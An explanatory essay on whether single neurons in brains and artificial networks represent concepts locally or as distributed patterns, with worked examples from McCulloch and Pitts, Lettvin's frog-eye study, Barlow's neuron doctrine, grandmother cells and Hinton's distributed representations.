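# What Single Neurons Mean: Local and Distributed Representation in Neural Networks

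## One neuron per concept, or many neurons for each

An artificial neural network is a system of many simple computing elements that pass numbers to one another. These elements are called units, or neurons after the brain cells that inspired them. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units in small steps until the network does its task well. The strengths then hold what the network has learned as unlabelled numbers rather than as written rules, so anyone who wants to know what it has learned has to work it out from those numbers. An obvious place to start is to ask what it means when a single unit becomes active.

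People who study the brain faced this question before today's networks existed. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, sorted the traditional answers into two extremes. Either each concept has its own neuron, or every concept uses the whole population of neurons, much as every part of a hologram holds some information about the entire image. Most of the debate since then has been about the positions in between, and following it requires knowing what a unit computes.

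### Units, layers and activation vectors

Each connection into a unit has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. The unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection and adds up the products. Networks differ in how they turn this sum into the unit's activation. The simplest rule, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart used in their 1986 book chapter *Distributed Representations*, sets the activation to 1 if the sum exceeds a fixed threshold and to 0 otherwise.

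Three units could all receive the same two inputs, one measuring how red an object is and the other how round. A red circle might score 0.9 for redness and 0.8 for roundness.

| Unit | Weight on redness | Weight on roundness | Threshold | Sum for the red circle | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

Units that work side by side like this form a layer, and the list of their activations on one input is the activation vector, which is (1, 1, 0) for the red circle. A red square, with redness 0.9 and roundness 0.1, gives (0, 1, 0). A green circle, with redness 0.1 and roundness 0.9, gives (0, 0, 1). Each vector is a point in a space with one axis per unit, so these three objects are three points in a three-dimensional space. Many modern networks use graded activations instead of on and off. A common rule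 subtracts the threshold from the sum and keeps the result if it is positive, which would give (0.2, 0.4, 0) for the red circle. The same arithmetic applies to the layers of a large network, which have thousands of units and so thousands of axes.

### The definitions of 1986

Hinton and his co-authors also gave the definitions that most later writers use. In a local representation, each entity has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, each entity is represented by a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities.

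The second definition requires both that each concept use many units and that each unit serve many concepts. Suppose an engineer gave the concept "red circle" ten identical units for safety, and gave every other concept ten units of its own. Each concept would occupy many units, but no unit would serve two concepts, so the scheme would be local except in the number of units per concept. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, van Gelder found in 1991 that connectionists used "distributed" in several senses, one of which requires only that an item extend over many units. He preferred a stronger sense, in which different items have to share the same resources.

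A distributed representation can be confined to one group of units within a network. Hinton and colleagues described an arrangement that is "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They expected separate groups of units for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each group.

### Thorpe's coloured shapes

In 1989 Thorpe wrote a set of example codes for coloured shapes to show the range of possibilities between local and distributed codes. Olah (2023) returned to them in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note that shares its main title with the 1986 chapter. The versions below use four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen possible objects, and every unit is either on or off.

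The pair code gives each combination of colour and shape its own unit. Thorpe called this a local code. It needs sixteen units:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 | unit 4 |
| Green | unit 5 | unit 6 | unit 7 | unit 8 |
| Blue | unit 9 | unit 10 | unit 11 | unit 12 |
| Black | unit 13 | unit 14 | unit 15 | unit 16 |

An observer who sees unit 6 come on knows that the object is a green square, and can ignore the other fifteen units.

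The property code, Thorpe's "semi-local" code, has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all. Every object turns on two of them:

| | Red | Green | Blue | Black | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green star | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Black square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

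Here an observer who sees one active unit knows one property of the object, but not which object it is. If the green unit is on, the object is green, but it could have any of the four shapes.

The dense code makes do with four units, A, B, C and D. Four on-off units have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns, exactly enough for sixteen objects. Which object gets which pattern is arbitrary; this is one possible assignment, with the digits in the order A, B, C, D:

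| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0000 | 0111 | 1001 | 1110 |
| Green | 0101 | 0010 | 1100 | 1011 |
| Blue | 1010 | 1101 | 0011 | 0100 |
| Black | 1111 | 1000 | 0110 | 0001 |

Suppose the observer sees that A is on. A comes on for triangles and stars if they are red or green, and for circles and squares if they are blue or black. That makes eight objects, two of every colour and two of every shape, so the observer has halved the possibilities but knows no more about the colour or shape than before. The green square turns on only C, but C also comes on for seven other objects. To identify the green square, the observer must also see that A, B and D are off.

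| Code | Units needed | Objects still possible if one given unit is on | Objects still possible if it is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Property | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Dense | 4 | 8 | 8 |

A unit in the next layer is also limited in what it can read from these codes, because it can only compare a weighted sum of the units below with a threshold. Suppose such a unit should come on for black circles and blue triangles, but not for black triangles or blue circles. With the pair code, it needs only positive weights from units 13 and 11 and zero weights from the others. With the property code, no set of weights will work. The weights from "black" and "circle" would together have to exceed the threshold, and so would those from "blue" and "triangle", so the four weights would add up to more than twice the threshold. But "black" plus "triangle" must not exceed it, and neither must "blue"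 plus "circle", so the same four weights can add up to at most twice the threshold. Hinton and colleagues made the same argument about the coordinates of dots on a plane.

The dense code has the opposite weakness. A next-layer unit can single out the green square by giving C a positive weight and the other three units negative weights, but it cannot single out the red objects, because each of the four units is on for half of the red objects and half of the rest. Whatever the weights, the weighted sum has the same average over the red objects as over the others, so no threshold can separate the two groups. Olah points out more generally that dense codes do not let a later unit select most colours or shapes this way.

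All of this assumes one object at a time. With two objects, the pair code turns on two units. The property code has what the 1986 chapter calls the binding problem. Hinton's example, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, is a yellow triangle beside a blue circle, which turns on the same four units as a yellow circle beside a blue triangle. In the dense code, two objects can produce the pattern for a third that isn't there. A green square (0010) and a blue star (0100) together turn on B and C, giving 0110, the pattern for a black triangle.

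### Distributed with respect to what?

Whether the property code is local or distributed depends on which items are being represented, even when the network stays the same. The code is local for colours because each colour has its own unit. For coloured shapes it is distributed, since a green square is a pattern over two units, each of which takes part in four different objects.

In slides for an undergraduate course in Toronto, Hinton explains that every code is local in one respect, because every neuron must represent something. "Distributed" describes a many-to-many relationship between two sets, such as concepts and neurons, in which each concept involves many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Hinton compares the word to "moving", since a code is distributed relative to some class of items, just as an object moves relative to something else.

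Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, use a well-known 1981 model of reading to show that whether a representation is local or distributed depends on what is being represented. The model has three layers, with units for the strokes that make up letters, one unit per letter in each position, and one unit per word. People usually call the model localist, but its letter layer is local for letters and distributed for words, because the unit for an initial "t" comes on for "time" and for every other word in the model that begins with "t".

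Defenders of local codes accept the condition as well. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, calls a model localist "with respect to entities of a given type" if, for each familiar entity of that type, at least one unit responds maximally to it. This is looser than the 1986 wording because it allows several units for the same entity and weaker responses to similar ones. A unit for one's great-aunt, for example, may respond a good deal to one's grandmother if the two look alike. A localist model may also contain distributed representations of other things. Page rejects labels such as "semi-localist" as no more meaningful than "semi-pregnant". That seems right for the coloured shapes, since Thorpe's "semi-local" makes the property code sound like a compromise when it is fully local for one class of items and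 fully distributed for another.

Counting active units cannot settle what kind of code a network uses. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, imagine a network with one unit for each letter of the alphabet. A single letter activates one unit, which looks like a local code. Two letters shown together activate two units, which by the same count is a distributed code, even though the network has not changed.

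The choice of test items can mislead an experimenter in the same way. Stewart, Bekolay and Eliasmith (2011), in *Neural representations of compositional structures*, simulated a group of neurons that represented symbols as vectors of one hundred numbers, and presented them with different sets of symbols. When the symbols were plain shapes, one neuron fired only for "triangle". When they were categories such as shape, colour and size, the same neuron also fired for "colour". When they were coloured shapes, it fired at varying rates for many of them, though not for green squares. An experimenter who tested only plain shapes would have reported a triangle neuron. Stewart and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to call a representation local only with respect to a particular set of stimuli.

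Everyone agrees on the list of sixteen objects in the coloured-shape world, but the real world has no such list, and Plaut and McClelland think this is the deepest difficulty for local codes. Their example is a piece of toast that somebody ate on a particular morning. The eater met it only once, so no unit can have learned to stand for it. A single unit for toast in general would lose the differences between kinds of bread and ways of toasting, some of which will matter on some occasions. If every past piece of toast had its own unit, recognising the next piece would draw on many of those units together, and they argue that this is no longer a local representation. Page's restriction to familiar entities deals with the piece that nobody has seen before, but it leaves open how finely to divide toast into separate entities.

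### Three views of a single unit

There are three main views of what a unit in a network means. On the detector view, a unit tests its inputs for a certain pattern, and its activity stands for a proposition, such as "there is something red here". LibreTexts' *Categorization and Distributed Representations* similarly calls neurons "very capable detectors". On the pattern view, which people associate with the 1986 chapter, a unit has little meaning apart from the others because a concept is represented by a pattern over many units. On the direction view, which Olah takes, a unit is one axis of the space of activation vectors, and a concept is a direction in that space, not necessarily along an axis.

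Thorpe described a fourth code, "semi-distributed", that fits the direction view well. In this code, units A and B together represent "green", and units D and E together represent "square". No single unit means green, but a reader can recover the colour by adding the activations of A and B.

The two views are more compatible than they may sound. Spratling and Johnson point out that a unit responds to specific input patterns whether it belongs to a local or a distributed code. Even unit A of the dense code responds to a specific category of inputs, but there is no word for that category, which is "red or green with a triangle or star, or blue or black with a circle or square".

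The three views lead to different ways of inspecting a trained network when no one has a table of its code. A researcher who holds the detector view takes the units one at a time, collects the inputs that activate each most strongly, and tries to name what those inputs have in common. One who holds the pattern view records the whole layer and looks for inputs that produce similar activation vectors. One who holds the direction view searches for weighted combinations of units that track a concept, and examines those instead of individual units.

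A researcher can find nothing in a network with one method and read it easily with another. Examining units one at a time works perfectly on the property code. On the semi-distributed code, it finds units that each respond to a few properties, while a search for directions recovers both colour and shape. On the dense code, even a search for directions fails to recover colour, for the reason given above, and the researcher has to read all four units together to identify the object.

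A method can also find a feature that the network arguably doesn't have. Researchers often train a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, to test whether the layer represents some property. Such a probe would find "red" in the pair code by adding up the four units for red objects, but Olah does not think the pair code should count as having a feature for red.

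## The view that a neuron detects a pattern

The detector view began as a theory of the brain. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated each nerve cell as a logical unit whose firing is equivalent to a statement about whatever triggered it. Physiologists later found cells in frogs and rabbits that seemed to fit this description, and some psychologists still build models around such units. The core of the view is sound and is nearly a matter of arithmetic, but people often add the much bolder claim that a neuron detects something they already have a word for.

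### Firing as a proposition

A nerve cell either fires or stays silent, and a stronger stimulus does not produce a bigger impulse. Because a statement is likewise either true or false, McCulloch and Pitts regarded a neuron's response as equivalent to "a proposition which proposed its adequate stimulus", where the adequate stimulus is whatever suffices to make the neuron fire. If a skin receptor fires when something warm touches it, its proposition is "something warm touched the skin just now". A neuron deeper in the brain receives impulses from other neurons, so its proposition is some combination of theirs, and the wiring determines which combination.

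They made this exact with five assumptions. A neuron fires fully or not at all. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory connections are active at nearly the same moment. The only delay that matters occurs at the synapses, the junctions between neurons, so time can advance in equal steps. One active inhibitory connection prevents firing. The wiring never changes. They knew that learning breaks the last assumption, but argued that for any net that learns, there is an imaginary net with fixed wiring that behaves the same way. They added that this equivalence was formal and did not explain how learning happens.

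Under these assumptions they proved that, in a net without loops, the firing of every neuron is equivalent to a logical combination of earlier firings among the input neurons. They also proved the converse, that for almost any logical combination it is possible to construct a net in which one neuron fires exactly when the combination is true. The exceptions are combinations that are true when every input is silent, because a neuron that needs excitation cannot fire when none arrives. For example, a neuron can stand for "cold and no warmth" but not for "no warmth" alone. Palm (1986), in *Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts*, describes the result slightly more broadly, as covering every finite combination of elementary propositions. That is true if the net also contains a neuron that is always active, since "always, and no warmth" is equivalent to "no warmth".

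### Logic gates from threshold units

The on-off units from the opening example, which come on when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, can do the same work. Let x and y be two inputs, each 0 or 1. Four units with different weights and thresholds then give four different conditions:

| Condition | Weight on x | Weight on y | Threshold | x=0, y=0 | x=0, y=1 | x=1, y=0 | x=1, y=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
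| x AND y | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x OR y | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x AND NOT y | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NOT x | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The AND and OR units have the same weights and differ only in their thresholds. The NOT unit has a negative threshold, which keeps it on when it receives no input. The 1943 neurons had positive thresholds, so they could not compute NOT by themselves.

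Two inputs allow sixteen possible conditions, and a single threshold unit can compute fourteen of them. The two it cannot compute are "exactly one of x and y", known as exclusive or or XOR, and the opposite of XOR. A second layer solves the problem. In the first layer, unit P computes OR and unit Q computes AND, with the weights above. The output unit then computes "P and not Q":

| x | y | P: x OR y | Q: x AND y | Output: P AND NOT Q |
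|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

P could instead compute "x and not y" and Q "y and not x", with an OR unit on top. This network would give the same outputs, but none of its units would detect x and y together. McCulloch and Pitts noted that the same logical expression always has an indefinite number of different nets, and that nobody can infer a unique net from a sample of behaviour. Anyone who wants to know what a network's units detect therefore has to look inside it, even if they know its output for every input.

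### Which side of a plane

A threshold unit also has a geometrical description, in which its inputs x and y are the coordinates of a point. The points where the weighted sum equals the threshold form a straight line, and the unit is on for every point on one side of that line. With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a higher-dimensional flat boundary called a hyperplane. The weights set the boundary's tilt, and for given weights the threshold sets its distance from the origin.

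The four possible inputs are the corners of a square. The line for AND, x + y = 1.5, cuts off the corner (1, 1), and the line for OR, x + y = 0.5, cuts off the corner (0, 0). For XOR, the two inputs that should turn the unit on are at opposite corners, and so are the two that should leave it off. No straight line can separate these pairs, because the diagonals joining them cross at the centre of the square, which would have to lie on both sides of the line. The first layer changes the positions of the points. With the outputs of P and Q as the new coordinates, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both move to (1, 0), while (0, 0) and (1, 1) stay where they were. A straight line can then separate (1, 0) from the other two points.

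The geometry matters more when the inputs are graded. The first unit in the opening example had weights of 1 on redness and roundness and a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on when redness plus roundness exceeds 1.5. Calling it a detector of red, round things is an approximation, because a surplus of one property can make up for a shortage of the other, which is not how "and" works in logic or in ordinary speech. An object with roundness 1.0 and redness 0.6 turns the unit on, since the sum is 1.6, but an object that scores 0.7 on both does not, since the sum is 1.4.

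### The frog's eye

Sixteen years after the logical calculus, McCulloch and Pitts joined Lettvin and Maturana in publishing a famous study of detectors in an animal, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959). They recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve. Earlier physiologists had mostly tested such fibres with small spots of light. Haldan Keffer Hartline, for example, had sorted them by whether they fired when a spot came on, went off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues thought this method could be misleading. They compared the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports to a weather station in code. Flashing lights at him would reveal very little of his vocabulary, because his words are for things in the sky.

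They placed an aluminium hemisphere, fourteen inches across, around the frog's eye and moved various small objects over the hemisphere's inner surface with a magnet held outside. For each fibre, they looked for the stimulus that produced the most activity, and then for the aspect of that stimulus that mattered, in the sense that changing everything else made little difference.

They found four main types of fibre. The first fires when a sharp edge, lighter or darker than the background, enters a small region of the visual field, and keeps firing if the edge stops there. The second fires for any moving edge, and the third when the light dims over a wide area. The fourth type, which they called net convexity detectors, impressed them most. These fibres respond to a small dark object with a curved boundary that moves into the region, and they keep responding if it stops. A tenth of a second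 of darkness permanently ends the response. The straight edge of a large dark object has no effect, and objects lighter than the background have almost none unless they cast a shadow.

One demonstration used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's height. A convexity fibre did not respond when the experimenters waved the photograph in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they had "been tempted" to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach.

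In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalled that neither he nor Hartline at first believed much of the finding, although both had worked on the same cells. The claim that some cells respond only to movement in one direction struck them as especially odd. Barlow then remembered seeing a few frog cells with such a preference years before. He had been testing a different idea about direction, which the cells did not fit, and had not followed them up. He became convinced only when he and a colleague found directional cells in the rabbit.

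Barlow also explained how wiring could produce such cells, in terms close to the logic of 1943. A cell that fires well only when several particular cells below it are active together computes something like AND, which would explain why a cell responds to a whole black bar but only poorly to part of one. A cell that fires when any of several bar cells for different positions is active computes something like OR, so it responds to the bar wherever it appears. For the rabbit's directional cells, he and William Levick proposed "veto" cells that block the response to the wrong direction, which is AND NOT. But he pointed out that such schemes treat every variable as on or off, while real neurons fire at many different rates.

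Barlow suggested that the firing rate might signal certainty. Suppose a cell detects increases in light, and has adapted to a level at which ten particles of light arrive on average per unit of time. If fifteen arrive, the light may not have changed, since chance alone produces fifteen or more about one time in twelve. Chance produces twenty or more only about once in 290, so it is a poor explanation if twenty arrive. Barlow used the negative logarithm of this probability to measure the certainty that the light had increased, and compared it with recordings from cells in the cat's retina. The curves had some features in common, although the real cells levelled off at around a hundred impulses per second.

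### Barlow's neuron doctrine

In 1972 Barlow turned these ideas into a general theory, in a paper called *Single Units and Sensation*. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces its five principles, which he called dogmas. In paraphrase:

1. To understand how a nervous system works, study the interactions between individual cells, and not anything larger or smaller, because behaviour depends on how these interactions are organised.
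2. The sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Experience and development both match the trigger features of sensory neurons, meaning the patterns that make them fire, to patterns that recur in what the senses receive.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a few neurons out of a very large number at the highest levels. Each of these stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the events that a word stands for.
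5. When such a neuron fires fast, it is highly certain that its trigger feature is present.

The fourth dogma goes well beyond the frog experiments, in which neurons responded to small dark convex objects. Barlow proposed that the same kind of wiring, repeated level after level, would produce neurons that detect patterns as rich as the meanings of words. He presented the dogmas as speculative.

The neuroscientist David Marr objected to the first claim, which in its longer wording says that a description of how single cells respond to and influence one another is complete enough to understand the nervous system. In a reply that Information Philosopher quotes from his book *Vision*, Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain is watching what the cells do. But he held that such a description leaves out what the computation is for and why it suits the task. For example, a complete list of the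 XOR network's weights does not show that its output is useful for detecting when two switches are in different positions.

### Mothers and grandmothers

The fourth dogma raises the question of how specialised a neuron can be. The standard name for the extreme answer, the "grandmother cell", started as a joke. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces it to a story that Jerome Lettvin told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the story, a neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, however she appears. He removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but has no idea who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Gross dates the story to around 1969 in the article's text and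 to 1967 in its summary. The later date fits better because Roth's novel came out in 1969.

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already proposed the same idea in earnest. In a 1967 book that Lettvin did not know, Konorski predicted "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands, places and other familiar categories, with each group in its own area of the brain. He extrapolated from three findings. Cells in the cat's visual system became more selective from one stage to the next. Monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, an area low on the side of the brain, had trouble telling things apart by sight. In people, damage to particular areas could destroy the ability to recognise one category, such as faces.

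Both men imagined more than one cell for each person. The surgeon in Lettvin's story had thousands to remove, and Gross notes that with so many copies, losing a cell or two need not matter. Barlow rejected grandmother cells because he thought a single cell could not represent all the dimensions of what a person perceives. He proposed a small group of cells for each percept and called them "cardinal" cells. Because there are more cardinals than popes, the name plays on the single "pontifical" cell that William James had discussed in 1890 as the seat of consciousness.

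Portnoy's operation suggests testing for grandmother cells by looking for patients who have lost all knowledge of exactly one familiar person or thing. *Grandmother cells* (2016) reports that no such case is known, and counts this against the idea that these cells have any function. The argument is weaker than it looks, because if thousands of cells for one grandmother lie scattered among cells for other people, no stroke or injury will remove all of them and nothing else. Recordings of highly selective cells in human patients are more direct evidence, though they have their own difficulties.

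### The localist case in psychology

Psychologists who build network models of reading, speech or face recognition must choose whether to give each word or face its own unit. By the 1990s most chose not to. Page (2000) argued in *Connectionist modelling in psychology* that they had underestimated models with such units, and Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues later extended the argument.

Page counts a model as localist for a type of item, such as words, only if every familiar item of that type has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. A model with such units for only some familiar words does not qualify. But a unit may also respond more weakly to other items, so Page treats grandmother cells as only one kind of localist representation. Page complains that critics attack a cell that fires only for one's grandmother, though hardly anyone has proposed one.

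A small example shows what word units can do. Suppose a reader sees a "c", a smudge and a "t", and the smudge looks 0.6 like an "a", 0.3 like an "o" and 0.1 like a "u". Each word unit adds up the evidence for its three letters:

| Word unit | First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| cot | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| cut | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
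| can | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

The most active unit identifies the word, and its activity can set off the next step, such as saying the word aloud. The other sums show which mistakes are likely, with "cot" more likely than "can". A modeller can lower the thresholds for common words so that they win close contests. If the model has several units for each word, it can lose one without losing the word. *Sticking to the manifesto* (Page, 2000), a reply to critics, adds that localist units can implement several established theories in psychology, including theories in which people classify a new thing by comparing it with remembered examples or with a typical case, and theories of memory for sequences.

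*Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (Cook, 2000) argues that the greatest advantage of localist models is that a theorist can see what they are doing, whereas distributed models cannot normally be interpreted and so contribute little to psychology. This is a real advantage for a theory, but it is not evidence that a brain or a trained network works this way, because the modeller put the word units there and labelled them. Page himself says that backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors, does not typically produce word units in the middle layer of a network that learns to map the sounds of words to their meanings.

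The localist case faces two further difficulties. *An extended local connectionist manifesto* (2000), which is friendly to the approach, objects that Page's model has no account of events, situations, actions and plans. These are harder to account for than words because people meet new ones every day and each has parts in particular roles. The second difficulty is that the case is hard to test. When recordings from one area of the brain suggest a distributed code, Bowers replies that a later area may still use local units. Page accepts the logic but finds it "somewhat unsatisfactory", because anyone can say that their favourite code must be somewhere else. He is right, and a localist who wants the claim to be testable has to say where the units should be.

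### A condition need not be a concept

The detector view contains two claims. The first is that every unit tests whether its inputs meet a condition. This is true of a threshold unit by definition, in both local and distributed codes, so a unit's response to some patterns and not others is not evidence for either kind of code. The second claim is that the condition matches a concept that a person would recognise and could name, which the unit's arithmetic does not guarantee.

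A unit with ten on-off inputs, a weight of 1 on each, and a threshold of 4.5 comes on when at least five inputs are on, which happens for 638 of the 1,024 possible patterns. The unit is a rough bird detector if its inputs stand for feathers, a beak, wings, eggs and six other things typical of birds, but if they stand for ten unrelated properties, it computes the same sum and there is no word for what it detects. Written out with AND and OR, its condition is a list of 252 alternatives, each with five inputs. Unequal weights usually make the condition even harder to describe. A single threshold unit with only six on-off inputs can compute about fifteen million different conditions, depending on its weights and threshold, which is far more than the number of words in any language.

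Depth adds to the problem. McCulloch and Pitts showed how to express any neuron's condition in terms of the original inputs, by replacing each neuron in the formula with its own formula until only inputs remain. This always works in a net without loops, but the formula can grow enormously from layer to layer. Researchers have since fitted short logical formulas to units in trained networks. People can read these formulas, but they describe the units less accurately.

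An example from the 1943 paper shows that even a unit with an obvious name can fire under conditions the name doesn't describe. If a cold object touches the skin for only a moment, people feel heat. McCulloch and Pitts designed a net that reproduces this illusion. Its heat neuron fires if the warmth receptor was active one step earlier, or if the cold receptor was active three steps earlier and silent two steps earlier. A brief touch of cold meets the second condition. The label "heat" then describes what the person feels, but not what touched the skin. An observer who had tested the neuron only with warm objects would have no reason to suspect that cold could also make it fire.

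The frog's convexity fibres raise a related problem. They detect small, dark, curved objects that move against the background. In a pond, most such objects are insects, so "bug" is a useful label there. In the laboratory, they were mostly black discs on magnets. The frog also mistakes such objects for food. Lettvin and colleagues report that it will leap at any small moving object and starve among food that keeps still. Whether the fibres detect bugs therefore depends partly on where the frog lives, and the label could become false if the surroundings changed, even if the frog's neural connections stayed the same.

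Even when we know what makes a neuron fire, its graded activity also leaves open which proposition it expresses. For Lettvin and colleagues, a fibre measures how much of a certain quality the stimulus has. For Barlow, the firing rate may express how certain it is that a feature is present. A fibre firing at half its top rate could therefore mean either that something is moderately bug-like or that a bug may be there, and the rate alone cannot settle which is correct. The original argument from all-or-none firing does not settle it either, because in that argument a proposition corresponds to each impulse rather than to a rate.

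Inspecting units one at a time can still be useful, but a name for a unit is a hypothesis. It should be tested on inputs that ought to leave the unit off as well as on those that turn it on. The photograph of flowers and grass was a test of this kind, and the fibre passed. It did less well with a dark square wider than the region it covers. The fibre did not respond when the square moved edge first, but it gave a good response when the square moved corner first, even though the corner of a large square does not look like a bug.

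## The view that meaning lies in the pattern across many neurons

On the detector view, you learn what a network has learned by finding which inputs activate each unit. Hinton and colleagues described networks in which this method reveals only part of what was learned, because the same units represent different concepts through different patterns of activity. They argued that such networks easily do several things that people also do easily, and that networks with one unit per concept need extra machinery to do them. Single units lack a meaning of their own in only some distributed codes. Later writers claimed this was true of such networks in general, but Hinton and colleagues did not.

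### Memory as completing a pattern

People can recall something from a partial description, even one that is partly wrong. Hinton and colleagues give the example of recalling someone described as an actor, intelligent and a politician. A conventional computer finds a record by its address, so it has to search for the record that best fits a description. Errors in the description make the search much harder, because the right record may not match every item.

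In the 1986 scheme, each active unit stands for a microfeature, a small property of the item. Each connection stands for a "microinference" from one microfeature to another, so a positive connection means that an item with one property probably has the other. A partial description turns on some of the units, and these turn others on or off through their connections. The activity keeps changing until it reaches a stable pattern, which violates the microinferences less than any neighbouring pattern does. If the description includes a wrong property, the combined input from the other units can turn off the unit for that property.

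To store a new item, the network adjusts many connections slightly so that the item's pattern becomes stable. An inactive pattern does not exist anywhere in the network, and because every connection helps to store many items, no single place holds a given memory. A pattern that has never occurred can also become stable if storing several other items happened to strengthen the connections it needs. Hinton and colleagues compare this to how people fill gaps in their memories with plausible details and later cannot tell those details from what they actually remember.

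### Chimpanzees and onions

A person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Hinton and colleagues argue that distributed representations produce this kind of generalisation automatically, because similar concepts have similar patterns.

Suppose that five units represent chimpanzees, three that turn on for every ape and two that turn on only for chimpanzees. Gorillas, gibbons and orangutans each have the same three ape units and two of their own. All connections to a "likes onions" unit start at zero. To learn that chimpanzees like onions, the network must raise the total input from the chimpanzee pattern to 1, which it does by adding 0.2 to each of the five weights. The gorilla pattern now gives a total input of 0.6 through the three ape units, although the network was never trained on whether gorillas like onions.

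The network then learns that gibbons do not like onions. Their pattern also gives 0.6, but it should give 0, so each of the five gibbon weights falls by 0.12. This lowers the total for gorillas, and also the total for chimpanzees, so the network has to practise the earlier fact again. The last row shows where the weights settle if it also learns that orangutans dislike onions and keeps practising all three facts until it has them right:

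| Stage of learning | Weight from each ape unit | Weight from each chimpanzee unit | Total for chimpanzees | Total for gorillas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chimpanzees like onions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Gibbons do not | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| All three facts, after practice | 0.09 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The network now associates a taste for onions mainly with chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues explain that the estimate for gorillas falls but may stay higher than it was at first.

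In a local network, changing the connections of the chimpanzee unit does not change the gorilla unit. A modeller can add generalisation by letting activity spread from each unit to the units for similar concepts. Hinton and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to distinguish the two schemes clearly, because in both, thinking of one concept activates many units. The main remaining difference is that the local network has one unit that serves as a "handle" for the concept, to which a theorist can attach a name.

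Automatic generalisation causes interference when similar items need unrelated responses. A network can avoid this by using patterns that do not overlap, but then it stops generalising.

Single units can still be meaningful on this view. In the example, the network can generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas because three units mean "ape".

### New concepts without new units

In a local network, each new concept needs its own unit. The network has to classify the concept as new at some point, then find a spare unit with suitable connections. There may be no such unit if each one connects to only a small fraction of the others. Hinton and colleagues imagine a million units, each with random connections to ten thousand others. A unit has a one in a hundred chance of being connected to any particular other unit, and a one in a trillion chance of being connected to six particular units. The chance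 that any of the million units is connected to all six is therefore only about one in a million.

Feldman and the computer scientist Scott Fahlman had proposed getting around this by connecting concept units through several layers of intermediate units. There are so many possible routes that one almost certainly exists between any two concepts. But each link then uses several intermediate units and wastes nearly all of their other connections, which Hinton and colleagues considered an inefficient use of a brain.

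A distributed network needs no spare unit, because it can slightly adjust many existing connections until a new pattern becomes stable. This can happen gradually, and one pattern can split into two related ones, as when a child learns to tell wolves from dogs. Choosing the pattern is difficult. Hinton and colleagues warn against choosing one at random, because it would require large weight changes that disrupt other knowledge. The best pattern uses units that already have roughly the right effects, which is possible only if the existing units have useful effects of their own.

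### Wig and leg

Distributed codes can also fail, as Hinton and colleagues show with a language of three-letter strings. The first letter is "w" or "l", the second is "i" or "e", and the third is "g" or "r". Of the eight possible strings, only "wig" and "leg" are words. A decision unit should turn on for these two and stay off for the rest.

Suppose the layer below has one unit for each letter. Let w, l, i, e and g be the weights from five of these units to the decision unit, and let T be its threshold. Four of the strings then set these conditions:

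| String | Should the unit come on? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| wig | yes | w + i + g > T |
| leg | yes | l + e + g > T |
| weg | no | w + e + g ≤ T |
| lig | no | l + i + g ≤ T |

Adding the two conditions for words gives w + l + i + e + 2g > 2T. Adding the two for non-words gives w + l + i + e + 2g ≤ 2T. No weights can satisfy both, which is also why none worked for the property code with black circles and blue triangles.

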